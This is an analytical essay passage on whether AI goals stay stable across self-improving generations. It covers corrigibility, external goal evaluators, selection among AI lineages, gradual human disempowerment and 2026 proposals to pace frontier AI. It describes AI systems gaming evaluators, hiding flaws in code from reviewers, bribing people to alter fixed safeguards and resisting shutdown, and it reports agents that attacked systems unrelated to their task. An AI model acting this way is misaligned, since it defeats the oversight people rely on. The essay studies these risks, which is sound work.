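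A commenter on Payor's post suggested that this chance could be acceptable if it shrank quickly enough from one generation to the next. If the risk of failure is 1% in every generation, the chance that a hundred generations all succeed is only 37%, and it keeps falling as generations are added. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the chance that every generation succeeds, however many there are, is about 98%. This is very demanding, because the risk has to be about one in 50,000 by the tenth generation, but it isn't absurd if each AI is better at checking than the one before. Payor answered that the agent would also need a reason to believe its own probabilities about safety. An estimate of one in 50,000 is unreliable if it is itself a product of the drift.

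### Stopping instead of drifting

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky proposed designing an AI so that bad reasoning would shut it down. He called giving an AI an arbitrary goal a "hideously bad idea" because the AI would keep pursuing it even if its thinking became irrational. He preferred *interim goals*. The AI would start with no final goal and would seek greater intelligence only because a more intelligent mind could better work out what is truly good. Every goal would depend on a chain of reasoning, so if the reasoning went wrong, the goals would collapse and the AI would become inert.

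The main objection is that a reasoner usually doesn't notice when its reasoning has gone wrong. A chain of reasoning with a subtle mistake still leads to a conclusion, and the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky's safeguard would catch an AI that could no longer justify doing anything, but not one that had justified something terrible. The proposal also depends on there being moral facts for the AI to find. Yudkowsky admitted that if morality depends on the observer, he could be "suicidally wrong".

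He later gave up the optimism behind the scheme, but the idea of a system stopping when it detects a fault is worth keeping, because such a system passes no error on to its successor. Goertzel used a similar standard, calling an AI *steadfast* if it either keeps its original goals or stops acting altogether.

### A goal-checker outside the system

Goertzel proposed separating the part of an AI that improves from the part that checks its goals. He first sketched the design in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). The title comes from a Chinese friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps nagging it about its original goals.

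A fixed *metaprogram* uses a search program to look for a better version of the program that controls the AI's actions. A prediction program estimates what the world would be like under each candidate, and a *goal evaluator* outside the AI scores the results. The metaprogram then installs the candidate with the best expected score. The search and prediction programs can be replaced too, and a fixed tester checks each new predictor against records of the past. Almost everything that makes the AI intelligent can therefore change, while the metaprogram, tester and evaluator stay the same. Keeping this arrangement is also one of the AI's goals, so a candidate that planned to dismantle it would score badly.

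Goertzel conjectured that someone could prove that such an AI keeps its goals, provided the evaluator works as intended and nobody tampers with the hardware. He started a proof but didn't publish one. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) presents a later version, the "Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture", and argues informally that it may keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent.

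The argument depends mostly on its assumption about the evaluator. The evaluator has to judge futures devised by a much cleverer system, and the search will favour any candidate that exploits the evaluator's mistakes. If one candidate in a million deserves a bad score but gets an excellent one, a search through a billion candidates will find about a thousand of them. A stronger search makes this worse. Upgrading the evaluator in the same way requires another evaluator, which Goertzel called the "Chinese Grandparent", to check the upgrade. He accepted that the series has to end somewhere, perhaps with a human being or hard-wired code.

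Goertzel himself thought that preserving a formally defined goal probably isn't the hard part, if the AI accepts some limits on changing itself. He thought it would be harder to build an evaluator that updates the goal sensibly as the world changes. One commenter argued that a system with inflexible goals is certain to die out in the long run. Goertzel tended to agree, but said the arrangement only has to last long enough for people to grow into something greater themselves, perhaps over a thousand years. A soft Singularity requires even less, because the arrangement only has to hold until the transition is over. But the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and a fast loop can fit many generations into a short transition.

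By 2024, Goertzel no longer believed that fixed parts or guardian systems would work for AI at or above human level. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, he argued that a system's adaptable parts often find ways round its fixed ones, and that an AI could ask, bribe or negotiate with someone to change the "unchangeable" code. The 2010 design partly answers this, since an AI that wants to keep the arrangement has no motive to get round it, but this again assumes that the evaluator works.

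### When goals converge

Goertzel's new proposal was to give the AI *metagoals*, which are goals about how its other goals should change. Some rely on a theorem about *contractions*. If a process always brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeating it leads to a single resting point. In symbols, F is a contraction if

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y), with c < 1

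where F is one round of self-modification and d measures the distance between two states of the system. This is the r = 0.8 case, with c in place of r. (Goertzel applies the theorem to probabilities of states, and describes the proofs as rough sketches.)

The theorem guarantees that the goals converge, but not that they converge on the right ones. A true contraction makes the starting goals irrelevant to the final result. With c = 0.8, only about 1% of any initial difference remains after twenty rounds, so an AI that began by wanting to help people and one that began by wanting to harm them would end up with nearly the same goals. Convergence is valuable only if something keeps the final goals close to what people want.

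Goertzel also considered *moderated goal evolution*, in which goals may keep changing but only at a modest pace. This gives people time to notice a change, but it doesn't limit how far the goals can eventually move, because losing 1% per generation is also a modest pace. In the most flexible version, the AI's measure of "gradual" change also evolves gradually. The AI could then truthfully report that each change was small, even as its goals became ones its makers would never have chosen.

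### Is corrigibility an attractor?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed relying on an AI's overseers to keep it stable. In a 2017 essay, *Corrigibility*, he described an AI that helps its overseers find out whether they built it properly, correct any mistakes and stay in control. Most agents want to build successors that share their own goals, so they pass on their errors too. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseers'* preferences, even if it doesn't understand those preferences perfectly. It knows at least that the overseers want its understanding to improve. A roughly corrigible AI should therefore help make itself and its successors more corrigible.

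Christiano concluded that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", so designers don't have to get it exactly right at the start and then preserve it exactly. They only have to start close enough for r to be below 1. If he is right, Omohundro's argument also becomes much less worrying, because the goal the AI protects would include accepting correction.

Yudkowsky rejected this. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that corrigibility goes against the nature of goal-directed reasoning, because an AI can achieve very little once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist. An earlier MIRI paper, also called *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015), had run into this difficulty. It analysed an AI whose rewards made it indifferent to whether anyone pressed its shutdown button. Indifference removed the motive to prevent a shutdown, but it gave the AI no reason to keep the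 button working or to build one into its successors, so the button could easily be lost over many generations.

That result counts against adding a button to an AI that wants something else. Christiano's agent is different because accepting correction is part of what it is trying to do. Max Harms took this idea further in *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024) by proposing to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal can conflict with it. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about motives, but it leaves open whether developers can train such an AI, which is partly a question for experiments on current models.

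Even if corrigibility is an attractor, an AI may start too far away to be drawn towards it. Suppose r is 0.8 for a perfectly corrigible AI but rises by 0.005 with each point of inherited error, because an AI that misunderstands its overseers is also worse at helping them. If each generation adds one new point, the error settles at about 6 points if it starts below about 34, and grows without limit if it starts above that. If each generation adds two, the error settles at 20 if it starts at or below 20, and grows without limit if it starts higher. If each adds more than two, the error grows without limit wherever it starts. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Christiano and his critics could both be partly right. Corrigibility might be an attractor while each generation changes only a little, then stop being one when self-improvement produces larger changes.

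The overseers' wishes can also change. Goertzel pointed out in 2010 that contact with a superhuman AI would change what people want in many ways. A corrigible AI would follow those changes even if it had caused them by accident. Christiano's AI should avoid manipulating its overseers, but the line between informing and manipulating people is hard to draw, and if the AI draws it in the wrong place, the overseers will find the mistake hard to notice.

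### AI that writes the rules but doesn't govern

Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, would avoid relying on an advanced AI's goals to run anything important. "We need AGIs to produce solutions, not actions", he writes. He notes that hospitals, airlines and nuclear power plants use checklists and fixed procedures because people make mistakes. Large language models are also unpredictable, so he finds it paradoxical to replace fallible people with them in the places where society has worked hardest to remove unpredictability.

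Under what Rivelli calls *mediated control*, the AI designs an ordinary computer program or a written procedure with fixed rules. Experts test and revise the design, and the responsible political body, which could be a parliament or the voters in a referendum, decides whether to use it. Control is then carried out by conventional computers running the program or by people following the procedure. Rivelli requires the AI to write code in separate modules that people can test one at a time, and to explain how each module serves the purpose of the whole. Operators would keep monitoring the program after they switch it on. The program doesn't redesign itself, so errors can't build up through repeated self-redesign.

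An obvious objection is that an unreliable author will write unreliable code. Rivelli relies on testing, human review and, for the most critical parts, mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. This is a fairly strong reply, because people can check a finished program much more thoroughly than the mind that wrote it. No method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave as intended, but reviewers don't need one if they can reject any program they can't check.

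Rivelli acknowledges that even some very simple rule-following programs do things nobody can predict without running them. He would choose programs without this problem where possible and monitor the rest.

Deception is harder to deal with. An AI with its own aims could hide a flaw in code that passes every test. Rivelli admits that no framework can guarantee safety against this, but expects to reduce the danger by training the AI mainly on science and engineering, giving it no power to act and keeping it out of the final controller. He also argues that the finished programs, unlike language models, can't deceive. That is true but doesn't help much, because a program can carry out its author's deception without having intentions of its own, and fixed rules make it do so reliably. Rivelli suggests that human reviewers ask the AI to explain any program that is too complicated for them, but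 this makes them depend on the AI's honesty when they are least able to check it.

He also considers the objection that his plan would lead to a "poor singularity", since fixed rules may never be enough to manage the climate, the world economy or large social changes. He concedes that people could return to neural networks to manage such systems. He would keep fixed rules for the most dangerous systems and allow mixed designs elsewhere. He accepts the lost benefits for the sake of prudence, which is a sensible trade for a power grid.

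But mediated control limits only what AI may run and leaves open how AI improves. A laboratory could follow all of Rivelli's rules for hospitals and power stations while its models kept designing their own successors. To apply the same rules to a successor, reviewers would have to inspect it before allowing it to work. A neural-network successor isn't the kind of readable, rule-following program his method is designed to check.

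## The argument that competition would wear away a benign start

Suppose the takeoff is slow, most AI systems care about people at least a little, and each one passes its goals on to its successors intact. Natural selection could still make the average AI worse for people. Systems that care less, or that put more of their effort into growing, may leave more copies than the rest, and after enough rounds of copying they would make up most of the population, even without goal drift in any single line of systems.

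### From a good start to a bad end

This version of the objection starts from a mostly favourable scenario. Early superhuman AIs turn out fairly kind, and experiments on roughly human-level systems are a decent guide to how somewhat stronger ones behave. People keep some control over the stronger systems and use them to build defences that detect and stop attempts at runaway self-improvement. The new economy has something like property rights and treats Earth as a protected zone. But nobody controls the takeoff worldwide or has solved alignment well enough to hand the remaining problems to a vastly more capable AI.

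Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, so they multiply quickly and differ from one another. Among the many lineages (a lineage is a system together with its copies and successors), at least one sets out to gather as many resources as it can, and its descendants inherit that goal. Because power is spread over many centres, no one can stop it. This does little harm at first, since the solar system has enough unclaimed matter and energy for every lineage to grow. Once those run out, one lineage can grow only at another's expense. Defence may be easier than attack at first, but probably not against a lineage that has taken over whole star systems.

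Ordinary people would be slower and weaker than any of these lineages. The conclusion is that most biological humans would die, or die out, within roughly 10 to 80 years of the smooth takeoff. This is only a moderately confident guess, and it rests on a long chain of assumptions that nobody can test yet.

Kindness in the first generations helps only if it lasts, and history suggests that ordinary human decency is a weak protection when one side is much stronger. Britain went to war with China in the nineteenth century when China tried to stop the opium trade. The difference in power was enough to cause this without any selection, so AIs controlled by a few people could also endanger everyone else.

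### The dream time

Robin Hanson described a much slower form of the process in *This is the Dream Time*. Income per person has risen in recent centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. This can't go on indefinitely. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow about 10^3000-fold in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, have far more children than their neighbours. Hanson argued that unless "strong central controls" prevent it, such groups will eventually grow faster than the economy and bring most people back to near subsistence.

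On this view, the present is a brief "dream time" in which people are rich enough to live long and happily while acting on beliefs and values that do not help them survive. Hanson thought their later, poorer descendants would still be "basically happy". Almost fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he admitted he had not thought much about how hard and painful the return of selection might be.

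*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that the danger could arrive much sooner. Human populations grow slowly because many people don't want large families and children take years to grow up. Neither limit would apply to AIs or to *uploads*, which are scanned human brains running on computers. A copy is an adult at once, so a population of uploads could double within days.

Bostrom also asked whether the winners would have any value. In one of his scenarios, uploads save effort by hiring specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decisions. Uploads that keep doing these tasks themselves lose out to the rest, and the result is a rich and intelligent society with nobody conscious in it. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious, but non-stop drudgery is the most competitive way to live, so humour, love and play disappear. Play might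 survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, but Bostrom doubted it because advanced minds could prove their abilities by letting an auditor inspect them.

He did not predict either outcome and saw no strong reason to think future conditions would favour or oppose them. He wanted to undermine the comfortable belief that evolution can be trusted to keep producing better things.

### How fast selection works

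Suppose a resource-seeking lineage starts with 1% of the population and grows 5% faster than everyone else in each generation. Its ratio to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.05 every generation. The lineage reaches half the population when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which happens after about 94 generations.

| Generations | Share of the faster lineage | Time at 25 years a generation | Time at one month a generation |
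|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 47 | 9% | 1,175 years | 3.9 years |
| 94 | 50% | 2,350 years | 7.8 years |
| 141 | 91% | 3,525 years | 11.8 years |
| 188 | 99% | 4,700 years | 15.7 years |

A process that would take more than 2,000 years among humans could therefore finish in under 20 years.

The lineage's initial rarity matters much less than the size of its advantage. Starting at one in a million instead of one in a hundred only triples the time it needs to reach half, to about 283 generations. If its advantage is 1% per generation instead of 5%, a lineage that starts at one in a hundred needs about 462 generations, or 38 years at one generation a month.

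Nobody knows how large the real advantage would be, and for some kinds of caring it could be tiny. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. If using those resources slowed a lineage's growth by a billionth per generation, lineages that didn't use them this way would need about 4.6 billion generations to go from a 1% share to half. Even at one generation a day, that is almost 13 million years. A weak concern for people could therefore survive a great deal of competition, as long as acting on it takes very few resources.

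Sparing the planet may mean giving up a large part of the available resources at the start, when most of the mines, factories and power stations are still on Earth. Redwood Research adds that slight concern would not be enough in an AI so impatient that it would lose much more than a millionth of what it cares about if it were delayed by a month. Selection this weak also would not preserve concern, which could still disappear by accident.

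Restraint slows a lineage's growth more than kindness of this sort does. A lineage that leaves half the available resources to others gives up half of its possible growth, and competition would remove that habit quickly. So the arithmetic gives much stronger support to the claim that greedy lineages would come to dominate than to the claim that they would kill everyone.

### Losing influence without a takeover

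People could also lose out to AIs that have no ambitions of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot work without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses cater to people because people have money, which most of them get by working.

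If AI does the work, the second reason disappears and the first becomes weaker. A government funded by taxes on AI companies resembles an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might obey it. Harmful ideologies have also had a limit until now, because an idea that destroyed its followers lost the people who spread it. AIs could keep spreading such an idea without human followers.

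This can happen even if no one wants it. A company that has people check every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Using one system to protect people from another can make matters worse. If the state redistributes the profits of AI, for instance, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures also reinforce one another, since economic power brings political influence, which is then used to gain more economic power.

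For a long time the change might feel like success. Suppose people control 90% of an economy and their part grows by 5% a year, while the part that AIs direct grows by 30%. After twenty years people are more than two and a half times as rich, but they control only 11% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. It becomes *absolute* if AI businesses then outbid people for land, energy and other necessities.

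The oil states show that the mechanism is real, but not that it always takes hold. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But Norway still needs its workers and taxes them, so it is at best a weak test of what happens when a state doesn't need its people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only positive feedback. In them, each loss of influence leads to another, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies notice what is happening, form movements and fight back. They may do so before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. Jedlička calls such a sudden break a *social singularity*, and people's expectations of advanced AI could be enough to cause one.

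This is a fair criticism, because a scenario without damping will always run away. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, but they mostly answer that the same incentives would weaken each line of defence. A stronger answer would be that strikes, tax revolts and mutinies have worked because somebody needed the workers, taxpayers or soldiers. If so, resistance provides less damping as AI improves, and it has to succeed early. It also might not keep the transition gentle, since Jedlička expects that it could involve major social conflict.

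### Could the AIs agree to stop it?

Greedy lineages would also threaten the other AIs. Any system that values something besides growth could lose what it values, and intelligent systems should be able to foresee this. They might then agree to limit the competition.

Bostrom considered two ways of doing so. One is to prevent dangerous variants from arising, but he thought this could only be a supplement, because learning, growth and new combinations of modules produce surprises even when every copy is perfect. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves in large numbers and give up leisure to get ahead. The other way is to change which traits help a lineage grow. In the example above, a charge of just under 5% of the faster lineage's size each generation would hold its share at 1% indefinitely. Bostrom suggested taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds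 that keep more human ways of living. The mindless systems could then keep doing useful work without taking over.

Timing is a serious problem for this reply, because an agreement would have to come while the restrained lineages are strong enough to enforce it. With monthly generations, they still make up 91% of the population after four years, but only 9% after twelve. AIs that think quickly could negotiate quickly, but they might design their successors faster too. An early AI might also care about people without caring whether its successors do, and then it would have no reason to give anything up for an agreement.

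Bostrom argued that the charge also has to apply everywhere, because if only one country or coalition imposes it, that group grows more slowly than its rivals and selection resumes between groups. He concluded that only a *singleton* could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a self-enforcing moral code.

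Tomasik thinks competition will probably end in a singleton eventually, because "evolutionary competition is not a stable state, while a singleton is." But he adds that the singleton could break down if it is only an agreement between factions that still disagree. Bostrom suggested that advanced minds might avoid this by letting others inspect their motives and binding themselves permanently to an alliance. That would make their promises much more reliable than human treaties, but it assumes we can read an AI's motives and lock them in, which would itself solve much of the alignment problem.

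### Whether property and law would hold

Hanson's own answer is to rely on law. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he argues that people should care more that robots are productive and law-abiding than that robots share their values, just as they do with immigrants. He compares preparing for a time when robots are far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in, a comparison that Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes approvingly. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. If the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they have their own reason to uphold it. Hanson adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many people's descendants alive among much richer neighbours.

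Salib and Goldstein (2026) would give AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that without these rights, people and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off at peace. With these rights, the two sides can make many small trades, and the value of future trade gives both a reason not to attack. Guive makes a similar point about AIs with strange goals in *The case for AI property rights*. An AI that wanted only paperclips could earn money to buy them, and a revolution would endanger its savings.

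How well this works depends on what people still have to sell. Suppose trade with people is worth 1 unit a year to an AI that counts each year as 10% less important than the one before. All its future trade is then worth 10 units, so it would lose by seizing human property worth 5. If better machines reduce the value of the trade to 0.4 a year, the total falls to 4, and the AI would gain by seizing the property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* gives a similar calculation, in which a stronger party at first sight gains by taking property if its value to the taker, minus the cost of taking it, is greater than anything the owner would produce with it. Its author had expected law to fail at that point but became somewhat more hopeful.

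Hanson's argument can hold even after trade ends, because seizing property would still damage a legal order that the AIs need for themselves. But they could avoid most of that damage by changing the law first. Bostrom warned that the stronger side can rob the weaker through legislation. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was very powerful when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

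Even perfectly secure property would not preserve people's share of all resources, because those in space belong to nobody yet and the fastest-growing lineages would probably reach them first. Bostrom therefore distinguished two ways a group can be outcompeted. It can lose what it has and die out, or keep what it has while becoming an ever smaller part of the whole. He considered the second outcome a disaster too, because it wastes resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Hanson's retirees, however, would have a comfortable old age under it. A shrinking share is compatible with a soft Singularity if that only means people live through it well, but they would then depend on the goodwill or legal habits of others.

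### A permanent safeguard and its price

A safeguard against selection would have to last as long as selection could restart. It would need enough power to stop any lineage anywhere, and enough judgement to tell a dangerous newcomer from a merely strange one. If it were too lenient, greedy lineages would spread, and if it were too strict, it would freeze the world as it was when the safeguard began. Bostrom thought a singleton could avoid stagnation by allowing most experiments and intervening only when one turned malignant, but he warned that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. That kind of mistake is called *lock-in*, and it is a risk here because a safeguard that provides stability could also make a bad order stable.

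Some people therefore prefer to deal with the dangers already in sight instead of trying to secure the future permanently. Someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen mills, ships and trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. Any detailed plan made then for a permanently good future would have failed, and a powerful attempt to carry it out could have done a lot of damage. Today's planners may be in a worse position, and the people most likely to control a permanent safeguard may not be the ones anyone would choose.

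The steam engine is a good argument against detailed plans, but people had far more time to correct their mistakes then. They could manage without such plans partly because selection was too slow to matter. Only about twelve human generations have passed since 1712, and in that time a lineage with a 5% advantage would have grown from 1% of the population to less than 2%. At one generation a month, twelve generations would take a year.

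Temporary measures might provide some of that time without permanently settling the future. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to support human participation, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting which assets AIs can own. They expect such limits to be stopgaps, because the more valuable the forbidden activity is, the harder companies and countries will try to get round them. They also propose AI delegates to represent people's interests at machine speed, which would be easier to keep because they add to human influence without restricting anything.

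To make the pessimistic conclusion likely, its defenders need to show that restraint would noticeably slow a lineage's growth in every generation, and that many generations would pass before anyone could enforce a limit. They also need to explain why the winners would destroy people who take almost no resources to support. Those who think a benign start would last need to identify a protection for humans that doesn't weaken as AI improves and human bargaining power falls. The most promising candidate is a legal order that AIs need for their own dealings, provided that they can't easily make an exception for humans.

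## Holding the pace by agreement, or halting instead

Most protections for people would take years to set up, so someone may have to keep the takeoff slow in the meantime. In 2005 Vinge suggested aiming for a soft takeoff by amplifying human intelligence. If researchers working closely with computers become more capable as fast as the AI they are building, they will still understand it well enough to correct it.

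But cleverer researchers also build better AI, so amplifying human intelligence speeds up the AI progress it has to keep up with. If most of the extra ability comes from the computer, people may also end up with nothing left to contribute, as happened to chess players who partnered with programs. A reader of Vinge's 1993 essay worried that amplifying a few individuals would create a sinister elite.

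Biological amplification would leave more of the thinking to people, but it is slow. A child whose parents chose an embryo for its likely intelligence still needs more than twenty years to become a researcher. Somebody would have to hold AI back for that long, so this version of Vinge's route depends on controlling the pace by other means.

### Who would set the pace

In 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began asking for limits on their own speed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic asked in June for a way to slow or pause development if AI started improving itself faster than society could manage. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies start slowing down immediately. He wrote that AI was already speeding up its own development, and that a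 swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task in the Hugging Face incident.

Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, which left researchers with few dangerous failures to study. Current models do both, so time spent studying them is much more valuable.

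In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models and submit them to independent testing. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) describes the two rules that most directly affect speed. For 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model, a company could not use it to make later models more capable, with narrow exceptions for safety work. The authorities could also stop the training or use of a very capable model that fell short of safety standards.

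OpenAI's leaders prefer to limit capability itself. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could be, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a more measurable limit. It would be based partly on *pretraining loss*, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Each company would promise not to cross a given limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI.

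Under the most ambitious plans, governments worldwide would gather AI chips into a few places they could all inspect, and an international body would decide which large training runs could go ahead. The same arrangement could enforce a complete halt.

| Plan | Who sets the pace | What it restricts | What allows the next step | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | The US government | New models' work on their successors, and models that fall short of safety standards | The wait ends and the model meets the standards | Evaluators inside each company |
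| Pachocki's limits | Each company | Pretraining loss and other measurements | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Companies share their measurements |
| Global controlled takeoff | An international body | Large training runs | Approval of each run | Inspectors at known sites |
| Global halt | An international body | All frontier training | A decision to end the halt | Inspectors at known sites |

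Amodei's waiting period would add a delay to the improvement loop. In the earlier example, with a gain of 1.5, a hardening of 1 and a pace of 10, an unexpected lead in capability doubles in about seven weeks. If each new model had to wait 73 days before contributing to research, the lead would take about six months to double. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic is voluntarily trying out, it would take only eleven weeks.

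So a wait of two or three months could slow a very fast loop considerably, but the lead would still grow, because older models would continue the research and R would still be 1.5. This supports a criticism by Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Yoon as saying that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The criticism applies more to the waiting period than to the power to stop unsafe models, which could end the acceleration if officials were willing to use it.

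### Why an agreed pace might slip

Even companies that want a slowdown have reasons not to go first. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI did pause its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But it released Astra even though outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

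Rodriguez also notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. If every company had such a rule, a small breach by one would allow the others to relax their requirements too, and the breach would spread through the industry. For an agreement to be stable, breaking it has to hurt a company more than it helps, so that other companies don't need to do the same.

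Enforcing an agreed pace requires someone outside the companies to notice a breach. Anthropic says it postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from its 14-day wait. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company had disclosed a delay in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

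Embedded evaluators could answer much of this objection, because they could see the training schedule and what each model was working on. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have not given evaluators all the access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the letter of a law while hiding what matters. Evaluators also need someone with the power to act on the problems they find.

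Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough, but critics doubt that Anthropic will support strong laws. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, also quoted by Common Dreams, praised Amodei's November essay but said that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed did none of what the essay describes. Amodei has promised to make legislation that does one of his priorities.

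Washington is a larger obstacle. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the September proposal, but President Trump rejected it. Trump can also veto a bill, and Wiblin calculates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding the veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. After the November elections, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need many Republicans to join them. Voters might push some Republicans to do so, since 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think it is too slow.

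### Whether one country could slow down alone

The usual argument against slowing AI development in America is that China would catch up. If the United States is six and a half months ahead and halves its pace while China continues at full speed, China catches up in thirteen months. But Chinese companies learn from American models, publications and proven techniques, so they may slow down too. If China's pace fell by a quarter, catching up would take twenty-six months.

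ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. By this estimate, limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

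This makes a unilateral slowdown more stable than the race argument implies, but a follower that gets close enough to the front has less to copy and more reason to do its own research. Withholding models from the public also doesn't slow the improvement loop if the company keeps using them internally. The lead could therefore allow a year or so of caution, but probably not the decades that biological amplification needs.

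### Finding something to limit

Computing power is the simplest thing to limit, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. Such a limit works only as long as greater capability requires more computing power. Kaplan found that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a common threshold in AI regulation, and some of those models advanced the frontier.

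If better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with a third as much computing power each year, then after two years a run of 10^26 operations would achieve what now takes 9 × 10^26. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to cut the cap on training runs by two thirds every year, and eventually it would cover runs in small data centres that inspectors might never find.

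Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish suggested lowering the regulatory threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations. In the example, this would offset about two years of algorithmic progress. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report from a Chinese technology site, adds that McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because of the old threshold.

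*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called the news about training costs really bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would let everyone publish new algorithms, on the assumption that only monitored sites have enough chips to use them dangerously. If dangerous use takes less computing power, unmonitored groups become dangerous sooner. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not necessarily the strongest. He guessed that matching one of the strongest would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the latest efficiency improvements.

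Limits on computing power could still slow progress if they covered a developer's total supply rather than the size of a single training run. Kaplan regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and researchers need it to test new algorithms. A company with a tenth as many chips can run fewer experiments, so it will probably find improvements more slowly. A limit on the size of single training runs would not restrict those experiments.

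Pretraining loss has the advantage that it falls when algorithms improve as well as when developers use more computing power. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it much better than computing power for this reason, though not necessarily ideal. But developers can also make a model far more capable after pretraining, through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for successful attempts at a task. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a broad index of capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures:

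| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

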